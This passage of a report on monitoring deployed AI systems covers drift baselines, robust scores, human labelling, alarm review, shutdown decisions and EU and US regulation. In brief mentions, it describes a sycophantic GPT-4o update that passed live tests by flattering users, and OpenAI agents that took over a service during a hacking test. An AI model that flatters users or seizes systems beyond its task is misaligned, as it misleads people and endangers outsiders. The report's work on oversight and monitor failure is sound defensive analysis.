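The company can also compare an alarm with a second signal whose errors have a different cause, such as the share of customers who write again about the same order within a week, which doesn't depend on the judge. Suppose two monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of days. If their false alarms are independent, they coincide about once in 10,000 days. If half of each monitor's false alarms have a shared cause, they coincide about once in 200 days, and agreement is much weaker evidence. The nurses' complaints at Michigan had this weakness as a second signal, because they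 rose and fell with the number of alerts.

Waiting for two signals to agree also means missing more harmful changes. If each signal independently detects 80 percent of harmful changes, both detect only 64 percent, while at least one detects 96 percent. It therefore makes sense to investigate when either signal raises an alarm and to reserve disruptive responses for when both do.

### Keeping a frozen and a rolling baseline

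A frozen baseline measures how far the system has moved from its state at a known time, and a rolling baseline measures how far it has moved recently. An operator who keeps both can distinguish four cases.

| Frozen baseline | Rolling baseline | Most likely explanation | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The reading changed recently | Whether the change is harmful and whether it will last |
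| Alarm | Silence | The reading changed some time ago, or drifted slowly | Whether the change is acceptable, or the frozen baseline was wrong from the start |
| Silence | Alarm | The reading returned to its old level after a long absence | Whether this is a repair or a second fault that offsets the first |
| Silence | Silence | This reading has not changed much | Whether the system changed in a way that the reading doesn't measure |

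From day 28, the sepsis data are a real example of the second row, because only the frozen baseline still gave an alarm. For the third row, suppose that the refusal rate at the support company rises from 2 to 4 percent and the supplier reverses the change after 28 days. By then the rolling baseline consists of days at 4 percent, so the first day back at 2 percent looks five standard deviations too low.

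Alarms against both baselines are only weak evidence that the result isn't due to chance, because both monitors use the same current reading and one odd day can trigger them together. The second monitor also adds its own false alarms.

The argument for pairing baselines is based on arithmetic and on calculations with old records such as the sepsis counts. Fernandez's simulation doesn't show how much pairing itself helps, because its two scores used different inputs.

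### Using the median

One remedy for masking is to replace the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

In the earlier example, where 10 percent of the reference came from a regime shifted by six standard deviations, a typical new reading scored only 2.6. The median of the same data is 0.14 and the scaled MAD is 1.14, which gives

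(6 − 0.14) / 1.14 = 5.1

The advantage shrinks as more of the reference comes from the new regime:

| Share of the reference from the new regime | Score with mean and standard deviation | Score with median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 20 percent | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 40 percent | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 60 percent | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a rolling 28-day window and a threshold of three, typical new readings trigger the alarm for eight days after the change when scored with the median and MAD, compared with two days when scored with the mean and standard deviation. Larger shifts remain detectable for longer with the median and MAD. When 40 percent of the window is new, a shift of 12 standard deviations scores 3.8 with this method, while the score based on the mean can't exceed 1.2 for any shift.

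Once most readings in the window come from the new regime, the median reflects that regime, and readings from the old one look abnormal. When 80 percent of the window is new, a typical reading from the old regime scores −4.1, so restoring the old model would raise an alarm.

If more than half of the readings are identical, the MAD is zero and a score that divides by it is undefined. This would happen with the Mistral judge that gave 93 percent of cases the same score. The median is also less precise than the mean on clean data. The median of 28 normally distributed readings is only about as precise as the mean of 18.

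Robust estimates can create false alarms, because they treat any minority of the data as unusual. Suppose message counts on Sundays are four standard deviations below those on other days. A typical Sunday is 2.0 deviations too low when measured against the mean and standard deviation of the whole week, but 3.1 too low when measured against the median and MAD, so the monitor using the median and MAD raises an alarm on most Sundays.

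The median and the MAD resist a minority of bad data because of their mathematical properties, and the scores above follow from the assumed distributions. How much either measure helps on a particular service depends on how that service's readings behave.

### Suspending the monitor or resetting it

Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) propose a method for data with regular cycles, such as vibrations from a gas compressor. Their monitor learns a normal range for each point in the cycle and ignores readings within it. In their most favourable simulation, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 9 to 97 percent. A support company could use the same approach to set a separate normal range for Sundays.

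A regime change makes these ranges wrong, so Witulska and colleagues suggest using a separate detector for such changes. When it detects one, the system stops making anomaly decisions, retrains on data from the new normal conditions and then resumes. An operator who knows in advance that the process will change can schedule the retraining.

Suspending the monitor while it collects training data avoids many false alarms but leaves the system unprotected. Witulska and colleagues recommend at least three complete cycles of training data. For a weekly cycle, this means 21 days, or 210,000 conversations at a company with 10,000 a day. If harmful changes arrive at random once in 100 days on average, the chance of at least one during the suspension is 19 percent, and the monitor would learn to treat it as normal.

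The suspension also assumes that the new conditions are acceptable. If the regime change is itself the fault, retraining hides it. The company could reduce both risks by keeping some fixed limits, such as an alarm at 10 percent refusals, and having people check random replies. The suspension is a reasonable proposal, but it has no experimental support, because the simulations by Witulska and colleagues test the cyclic ranges and not the suspension.

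Resetting the baseline immediately after an alarm avoids the gap, but the new baseline is then estimated from very few readings. A mean of three independent daily readings is wrong by half a standard deviation or more 39 percent of the time. An error of that size can make CUSUM's false alarms 12 times as frequent or its delays much longer. An immediate reset also ends the alarm before anyone has investigated it. If the alarm was correct and the change was harmful, the harmful behaviour would become the new baseline.

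A compromise is to rebuild the baseline after an alarm but keep some old data. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for a radio network. The software predicts a limit that interference should exceed only 1 percent of the time, using separate estimates for different interference levels. When a version of CUSUM confirms a change, the software redraws the boundaries between levels from new data, sorts old readings into the new levels, and keeps a limited number in each.

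This approach used 5.7 to 13.2 percent less radio capacity than refitting on all past data with the old boundaries, and the share of time that interference stayed below the limit changed by at most one percentage point. Discarding the old data made the predictions worse, because estimating rare extremes takes many readings. When Mahmood and colleagues left the predictor unchanged, interference stayed below the limit only 59 to 75 percent of the time after most changes. This failure was not visible in the output, because the predicted limits still looked plausible.

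The result may not carry over to fault monitors, which must detect when readings leave the new regime. Suppose a harmless update raises a reading by four standard deviations, and the rebuilt baseline is half old data and half new. A further rise of three standard deviations would then put the reading only 2.2 standard deviations above the rebuilt baseline's mean, and could easily go unnoticed.

### Sampling human labels

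None of these baselines shows whether a change does harm. To find out, the company needs people to check a random sample of replies from all conversations. If they check only conversations that triggered an alarm or a complaint, they will overestimate the error rate and miss errors that triggered neither.

A random sample of replies gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the error rate. If 5 percent of replies are wrong, a sample of 200 estimates that rate to within about 3 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent, a test at the 5 percent significance level requires about 8,100 labeled replies from before the change and as many from after it. Larger changes can be detected with far fewer labels.

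Repeated tests also accumulate false alarms. Weekly tests at a 5 percent significance level have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm within a year. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software package for evaluating AI systems, describes a solution called a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true value with a chosen probability, however often the operator checks.

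*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses such intervals to raise an alarm only about harmful changes. The operator chooses a tolerated increase in the error rate, say 2 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the upper bound on the original error rate by more than this tolerance. Harmless changes in the length or style of replies don't trigger an alarm, and the method still works when labels arrive late or in batches.

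The remaining difficulty is the cost of labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add cheap labels from another model and use the human labels to correct them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

model's error estimate on unlabelled cases + (human estimate − model's estimate on the human-labelled cases)

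Suppose a judge marks 8 percent of 1,500 replies as wrong. On another 100 replies, the judge marks 9 percent as wrong, but people find only 6 percent wrong. The judge's rate is 3 points too high on these 100, so the corrected estimate for the 1,500 is 8 − 3 = 5 percent.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, as long as both groups of replies are random samples from the same period. If an abrupt change makes the judge worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. Human labels from before the change would not provide this protection.

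The full method also gives the judge's labels a weight estimated from earlier data. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with the human ones, and there are 15 replies without a human label for each reply with one, the best weight gives the same precision as about 1.9 times as many human labels used alone. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is zero.

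Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of the monitor ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. In a null-calibration control, they ran the monitor many times on a language model answering questions with no harmful change, and the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

The detection tests are simulations. In one, a small language model answers questions from standard benchmarks. Each step has one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, some questions are too hard for the model, and its average error rate passes the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raises an alarm around step 500, compared with step 530 when it uses only the human labels. In an image test, the error rate passes the tolerated level at step 600, and the alarm comes at about step 760, compared with step 800 using only the human labels. A monitor without any human labels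 never raises an alarm.

These gains are useful but modest. Better judges helped more. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The default settings in these tests allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, and a company that wanted a 1 percent chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose the support assistant's error rate is 5 percent for 200 days and then rises to 15 percent, and the company tolerates an average of 7 percent. The average takes 50 days to reach 7 percent, even if people label every reply. If the rise came after 1,000 days instead, it would take 250 days. GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches to make the monitor more sensitive to new changes. The evidence for prediction-powered monitoring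 consists of a strong proof about false alarms and encouraging simulations of detection, but does not include a test in a live service.

### Drift2Act

After an alarm, the operator still has to choose a response. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, software that makes this choice using a limited number of labels. It uses several drift measures to estimate the probability of each of four situations: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the relation between input and outcome, and a change that affects only one subgroup. It then requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to compute an upper bound on the error rate.

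If the bound is at most 20 percent, Drift2Act chooses among responses that need few resources, such as recalibrating the model's probabilities, adapting the model to recent inputs or requesting more labels. If the bound is higher, it hands cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retraining. The choice depends on the likely kind of drift. For example, adapting to recent inputs has an estimated benefit of 0.70 when the inputs have changed but only 0.30 when their relation to the outcome has changed.

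The tests use recorded or artificial data with planned changes. Labels arrive 50 steps late, and the budget is 3,000 labels. The table shows results for tissue images from several hospitals. A violation is a step with an error rate above 20 percent.

| Method | Total cost | Violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without a response | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
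| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

These apparently excellent results contradict the paper's own definitions. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery as the number of steps from the change until the error rate is 20 percent or less. A recovery time of 62 steps therefore implies at least 62 violations, but the table lists none. The other rows have the same problem.

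The published formula for the error bound also doesn't fit the results. Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels at once. At step 1,000, the formula adds 45 percentage points to the error rate measured on 64 labels, so the bound exceeds 20 percent even if every prediction is correct. Drift2Act should then hand over nearly every case, at a cost of 0.3 per step, but its total cost of 24.6 allows at most 82 such steps. Even with 1,024 labels, the formula adds 12 points. The experiments may have used a tighter bound or more labels than the paper describes.

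The proof that the bound holds is sounder. If the labelled cases are a random sample, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the true error rate never exceeds the bound. But this error rate is an average over 1,024 cases. If the error rate jumps from 5 to 60 percent, the average takes about 280 steps to reach 20 percent, and the label delay adds another 50. A system can therefore be wrong more often than right for over 300 steps while the guarantee still holds. Drift2Act is a useful way to connect alarms to responses, but its reported performance needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

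### Running old and new monitors in parallel

When the company plans an update, it can avoid much of the unprotected interval by running the new model beside the old one before the switch. Both receive the same messages, but customers see only the old model's replies. The company keeps using the old monitor and sets a new baseline and threshold from the new model's replies.

Giving both models the same messages also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, both models refuse 15, only the old one refuses 5 and only the new one refuses 25. The refusal rate has risen from 2 to 4 percent. If the models were equally likely to refuse, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 0.03 percent of the time. If each model had instead received a separate set of 1,000 messages, a difference in rates at least this large would occur about 0.9 percent of the time.

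A trial of this kind would quickly have revealed the large changes Shire and Kim found in their probes' false-alarm rates. It could also supply the successful runs that CURA's calibration requires, at least for tasks the new agent can do in a test environment. However, a hidden trial can't show how customers would respond to the new replies. The company can learn this only by giving the new model to some customers, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed such a live test because flattering replies scored well on the test's measures. Parallel running also doesn't help when the supplier makes a change without announcing it.

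The offline comparisons of old and new models support the basic method of running monitors in parallel, and A/B tests are a live version of it. Neither shows how much harm parallel monitors prevent.

### Limiting automatic responses

A monitor can respond faster than a person, but an automatic response to a false alarm can itself do damage. Whether automation is worthwhile depends on the cost of the response and the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose one alarm in ten is correct and a prompt response to it prevents harm worth 20 units. Responding to every alarm then prevents an average of 2 units of harm per alarm. In Drift2Act's cost units, this justifies returning to an earlier model, which costs 1.5, but not retraining, which costs 12.

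The response must also suit the cause. Restoring the old model helps if the supplier's update caused the fault, but not if the company has shortened its return period, because the old model still gives the old deadline.

Handing cases to people is safer only while they have time to handle them. The deepfake monitor that sent 99.7 percent of recordings to review would overwhelm almost any team. An operator can cap the share of cases sent to people after an alarm, and Lamaakal and colleagues require the system to keep handling a minimum share itself. Drift2Act waits at least 400 steps between returns to an earlier model and at least 800 between retrainings. These waits prevent repeated overreaction but delay the response to a second real fault.

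In the tissue-image test, Drift2Act intervened on 10 percent of the steps when the error rate was already acceptable, compared with 82 percent for constant adaptation. These figures come from simulation experiments whose other results conflict, so they are weak support for these particular limits. In live use, Anthropic's reversal of the token-selection change on Sonnet 4 is one example of an easy, reversible response that made sense under uncertainty.

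A person with the authority to accept the new regime, rather than an automated system, should decide whether to replace the frozen baseline, even though the replacement itself takes little work. Replacing it ends the alarm and removes the comparison that could later reveal a mistake. The company should keep the old baseline even after replacing it, so that it can check the decision.

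## Who should review an alarm, and by what procedure

Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools usually run their tests and send their alerts automatically, while people set the thresholds, read the logs and look for causes. Even a correct alarm has no effect unless people act on it. In June 2026, for example, staff at OpenAI investigated a correct alarm and let the activity continue.

### What practitioners report

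The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops, which had 33, 26 and 157 attendees. The attendees included professionals who build, deploy and evaluate AI systems, and some of their questions were basic. Some asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. One complained that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear, and another asked who could act on a finding.

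One attendee asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. Intervention can remove the evidence needed to check an alarm. If the support company's staff take over all questions about returns after an alarm, any wrong deadlines stop reaching customers, and the outcome data look normal whether or not the alarm was correct. To check the alarm, the company would have to keep running the assistant on those questions without showing its replies.

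Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human overseers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a live system. Workshop attendees added that human review is expensive and that qualified staff are hard to find. The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how common each problem is. The two smaller ones were invitation-only, and the organisers worked from notes, not recordings.

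Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources for evidence that monitoring works. Of these, 78 present a monitoring method or tool, but 45 of the 78 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Practitioners had developed or used the methods in all 45 unevaluated sources, since the review excluded any others. Most of the 45 are product websites. One vendor, for example, claims that its tool resolves incidents 20 to 30 percent faster but reports no formal evaluation. Some vendors may have good results that they haven't published, but customers can't check those.

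Published evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as accuracy and speed, and rarely measure how alarms affect the people who receive them.

The evidence on alert fatigue comes mainly from those people. The review includes eight interview studies with 126 participants in total, and 15 of its 94 sources report problems with thresholds or the quality of alerts. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews and case studies with similar findings. Engineers who don't know what is normal in a field set thresholds badly, and two-sample tests then raise too many alarms. Engineers also tend to write rules based on their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10 percent. They tend to explain these rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so a colleague who receives the alarm a year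 later may not know why the threshold is 10 percent.

Interviews can establish that alert fatigue is a common complaint, but not how many false alarms it takes before people stop responding or how many real faults they then miss. A company could measure this by inserting a few test alarms each month and recording how many its staff investigate properly.

False alarms also take up staff time when people do respond. At three hours each, the 365 or so false alarms a year from testing 100 measures daily would fill roughly two thirds of one employee's working time.

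### How likely an alarm is to be correct

Suppose a monitor produces one reading for each window of data, such as a day. It detects 90 percent of harmful changes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of windows without a harmful change. An alarm from this monitor can be less reliable than many people would guess, because its reliability depends on how often harmful changes occur. The table gives the expected counts for 100,000 windows.

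| Windows with a harmful change | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Chance of a harmful change when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 18,000 | 800 | 96% | 2.5% |

The first row might describe an ordinary day when nobody has changed anything. The last might describe the day after a supplier's update, if one in five past updates did harm. An engineer should treat the same alarm very differently on those two days, so it helps a great deal to know whether an update has just happened. A supplier that announces its updates makes its customers' alarms more informative.

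The false-alarm rate of 1 percent comes from the old model. After one of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, a probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1 to 15 percent. If the same happened here, only 60 percent of the alarms in the last row would be correct. Measuring the new rate requires data from the new model that is known to be free of harmful changes, so the company can't do it on the first morning, when it doesn't yet know whether the new model is harmful.

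The one-in-five figure is also uncertain. If it comes from four harmful updates out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. An alarm is correct 28 percent of the time if 6 percent of updates are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 15 percent, but 99 percent of the time if 44 percent are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent.

That range is wide, but a decision may not require a narrower one. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 28 percent, the engineer can take it without first settling the false-alarm rate. Eide and Holt (2026) recommend something similar in *ARC-2*, a proposal for governing autonomous robots. They argue that alarms for rare failures will often be wrong whatever rule combines the signals, so such alarms should trigger responses that use few resources.

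A day without an alarm is also less reassuring after an update. In another of Shire and Kim's cases, the probe's detection rate fell by half. If this monitor's rate fell from 90 to 45 percent, the chance of a harmful change on a day without an alarm would rise from 2.5 to 12 percent in the last row. The company should therefore check a sample of replies after every known update, even if no monitor raises an alarm.

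### Reviewing the refusal alarm

Suppose the refusal alarm reaches the support company's on-call engineer at nine on Wednesday morning, with refusals at 6 percent instead of the usual 2. A reasonable review has seven steps: preserve the data and the old baseline, check the instrument, look for a known change, sample outcomes, take a reversible precaution, decide, and record the decision. Evidence supports several of these steps individually, but their order is a matter of judgement. If the possible harm is serious, the precaution should come first.

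The engineer first copies the messages, replies, readings, thresholds and version numbers, and stops the rolling baseline from updating. This should happen immediately, because three days of new data can be enough to hide a change in a 28-day window. The copy also preserves evidence that the repair could destroy. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had taken over, it erased their messages. The copy will contain customers' personal data, so the company has to restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

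The engineer checks the instrument next because this is quick. Software classifies the replies to produce the refusal count, and the new model may phrase things differently. "I can't find that order" is not a refusal, but a crude classifier might count it as one. The engineer can read 50 of the replies marked as refusals in less than an hour. If 45 are real refusals, most of the increase is real. If only 15 are, the true refusal rate is about 1.8 percent and the classifier is probably at fault. For the alarm on the quality score, the engineer has the judge rescore the anchor items. The experiments with successive judge versions are strong evidence that this step is worthwhile.

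The engineer then checks the supplier's notices, the company's release log and the marketing calendar for a known change. Leest and colleagues give an example in which younger users' visits to a shopping site suddenly drop. If the cause is a campaign aimed at older shoppers, the drop is harmless. If it is a competitor's sale, the model might need retraining, and if it is a fault in the data pipeline, the pipeline needs repair. The drift alarm is the same in all three cases, and a better statistical test on the same visits couldn't tell them apart. The engineer can distinguish them using error logs and a calendar of campaigns.

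A change that happened shortly before an alarm isn't necessarily its cause. If a company makes five changes a day at random times, 99 percent of alarms, including false ones, will have at least one change in the 24 hours before them just by chance. If it makes one change a week, only 13 percent will, so a recent change is much more informative. The engineer should also check whether the change explains the details of the alarm. An update to the model could explain a rise in refusals on every topic, but a new battery product should affect only questions about batteries.

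None of this shows whether customers are worse off, so people need to check a random sample of replies. With 200 replies from before the change and 200 from after it, they would detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 15 percent about nine times in ten. At two minutes per reply, this takes about 13 hours of work, which three people can finish in a day. Reviewers should see the replies in mixed order, without dates, because someone who expects the new model to be worse may judge its replies more harshly.

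Suppose reviewers find nine wrong replies in the old sample and 31 in the new one, mostly wrong return deadlines. The alarm was about refusals, but the random sample also reveals the deadline errors. The statistical case for random sampling is strong, but the sample size of 200 replies is a compromise between reviewing effort and sensitivity.

The engineer can take precautions while colleagues are still reading replies, such as blocking the assistant from issuing refunds or replacing its answers about deadlines with a fixed text that somebody has checked. Both measures are easy to reverse.

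The review can then end in one of four ways:

- The system is at fault. The company repairs it or restores the old model, and leaves the baseline alone.
- The monitor is at fault. The company corrects it and tests it with inserted faults before trusting it again.
- The change is real and acceptable. The company sets a new baseline.
- The cause or the harm is still unclear. The company keeps the precaution in place, sets a date for the next decision and collects more labels.

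The last outcome is probably common. In Naveed and colleagues' sources, the most frequently reported difficulty is finding the cause of a problem among many connected components (31 of 94 cases). Without a fixed date, an unclear case can easily end up accepted because everyone has moved on to other work.

Finally, the company records what it knew, what it decided and why, including for alarms it dismissed. If 16 of 200 recorded alarms proved correct, it could estimate the share of correct alarms at 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 13 percent. The published incident reports lack this kind of figure. It doesn't cover missed changes, which the company can estimate only from samples taken on days without an alarm.

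No trial has tested the procedure as a whole. A company could test it in drills by inserting faults into copies of its data, assigning the faults at random to teams that use the procedure and teams that don't, and comparing how long each team takes and how often it is right.

### Who may silence an alarm or replace the baseline

At many companies, it is unclear who should review an alarm and how. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills are the second most common difficulty in Naveed and colleagues' review, reported by 30 sources. The possible decisions about an alarm carry different risks, which is a reason not to give one person authority over all of them.

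| Decision | Who could make it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the assistant or restore the old model | On-call engineer, immediately | A second person reviews the decision the next day |
| Silence repeated notifications | On-call engineer | The silence ends after 24 hours, and the monitor keeps recording |
| Lift a restriction | A reviewer outside the release team | People have checked a sample of outcomes |
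| Replace the baseline or threshold | A reviewer outside the release team | The old baseline keeps running in the background |

This division is a judgement that follows Eide and Holt's proposal, in which confirmed drift automatically narrows a system's permissions but widening them requires a person's approval. A needless restriction usually wastes some time and money, whereas a needless permission can cause irreversible harm. They are equally cautious about readings that improve, because a better score may mean only that the tasks have become easier or that something unmeasured has become worse.

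Eide and Holt also describe how to replace a baseline. The original records stay unaltered, and any confirmed failure that led to the review becomes a required case in the tests the system must pass before it gets a new baseline. For the support assistant, that would mean permanently adding questions about return deadlines to the test set. This rule is sensible and takes little work to follow, but Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposal as a whole is untested.

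Eide and Holt's framework seems too simple for cases where a system's surroundings have changed and the system hasn't. They would review the baseline and leave the system's permissions alone. But when the support company shortens its return period, the unchanged assistant starts giving wrong answers, and the right response is to restrict it until somebody corrects them. The framework would lead to that restriction only if its separate measures of task performance also detected the errors.

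The main argument for a reviewer outside the release team is that the people who launched an update want it to succeed. They may have a deadline, and they have usually spent weeks convincing themselves and others that the update is good. If they can also replace the baseline, they can end an alarm without fixing anything. US banking regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people who have the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. Independence alone is not enough, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the assistant will tend to approve whatever the release team proposes, and the team will overrule a reviewer who lacks standing.

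Independent review has drawbacks. The release team knows the system best and can often explain an alarm in minutes. An outside reviewer may also be too cautious, since people tend to blame a reviewer for an accident but not for a month of unnecessary delay. A week has 168 hours and people take holidays, so keeping one reviewer available around the clock takes about five full-time employees, which few small companies can afford.

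The division in the table avoids most of this burden. Only the decisions that reduce protection need the independent reviewer, and those can usually wait until the next working day. A small company could ask an engineer from another team to review them. During the wait, an outdated baseline keeps producing false alarms, which contribute to alert fatigue. Silencing the notifications for a day solves that without changing the baseline.

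There is little evidence that independent review helps. The conflict of interest is obvious, but the argument for independence includes no measurement of how many bad decisions an independent reviewer prevents.

### Shutting down or carrying on

An operator who suspects a harmful change has to choose between stopping the system and letting it run while the review continues. For harm that the company can express in money, a simple rule is to stop when

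probability of harm × hourly loss if the harm is real > hourly cost of stopping

Suppose the suspected fault, if real, makes 20 customers an hour each lose a refund of 30 euros, or 600 euros in total. Shutting the assistant down would leave 400 conversations an hour without an immediate answer, at a cost of 1 euro each. Shutdown is then worthwhile only if the probability that the fault is real exceeds 400/600, or about 67 percent.

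The company could also take a partial measure, such as sending only conversations about returns to its staff. If these make up 80 of the 400 conversations, at five minutes and 1.50 euros each, this costs 120 euros an hour and is worthwhile above a probability of 20 percent. The probability was 28 percent in the least favourable case above, so the company can justify this precaution before it knows its new false-alarm rate. But it would need about seven people to handle the questions. If it doesn't have them, it could use the fixed text about deadlines, which costs even less.

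The rule assumes that the company pays for the harm or cares about it as much as its customers do. It also treats all losses as repairable. A customer who missed a refund can still get it later if the company kept a record of who received a wrong answer. But the harm from deleting an account or giving a dangerous medical instruction may be permanent, so the company should stop at a much lower probability for actions like these.

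During OpenAI's test of hacking ability in June 2026, the agents could harm outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Pausing the test would have been a smaller problem, because it would have delayed some research and no customer depended on the test. This is a good argument for pausing first and investigating afterwards, even if most alarms in such tests are false.

An abrupt stop can also do harm. Eide and Holt describe a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. They want it to slow down, complete the movement to a safe position and hand over to a qualified person, stopping immediately only in emergencies such as a collision. Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also do harm. If the support assistant is stopped after cancelling an order but before issuing the refund, the customer has neither the order nor the refund.

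Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection. They propose that a suspended system return to service by first running with people confirming each important action, then going through a supervised trial and an audit. Having a way back into service should make staff more willing to stop a system on uncertain evidence, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

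### Current legal requirements

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about orders would probably not count as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so that the provider can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act.

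The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended the Act and changed the dates. Its preamble lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight among the reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

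Article 72 may already apply to some of those products. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I. If so, a manufacturer already has to monitor its product for compliance with requirements that mostly don't apply yet. That is odd enough that a provider should check the amended Act before relying on the later date.

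Article 72 concerns the AI system's performance. It doesn't limit a monitor's false alarms or missed changes, or require the provider to test the monitor. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by outsiders. Eide and Holt argue that this requirement should also apply to monitors, because a falsified reading can hide real drift or force a dangerous stop. But a monitor can have a wrong baseline even if nobody has attacked it.

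Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce them, and how they affect the device's benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Eide and Holt adapt the idea to systems that keep learning, where a monitor would measure departures from a pre-approved range instead of from one fixed version. The approach suits updates that a manufacturer knows about in advance, but it helps much less when a supplier replaces a model without notice. It also does not cover faults in the monitor.

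The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, covers the models that US banks use, such as those for credit risk. It replaces guidance from 2011 and contains the current definition of effective challenge. The agencies ask banks to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, and to monitor models that they buy from suppliers. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. That would also be sensible in the first days after an unannounced update.

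The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank's support assistant.

The guidance's definition of a model may include some monitors, though the guidance doesn't discuss faulty ones. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A sophisticated drift monitor could meet that definition, which would give the bank reason to validate it and have it independently reviewed. An alarm that goes off when refusals reach 10 percent would not, because the definition excludes simple rules. Read literally, the guidance could therefore apply to the monitor but not to the assistant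 it monitors.
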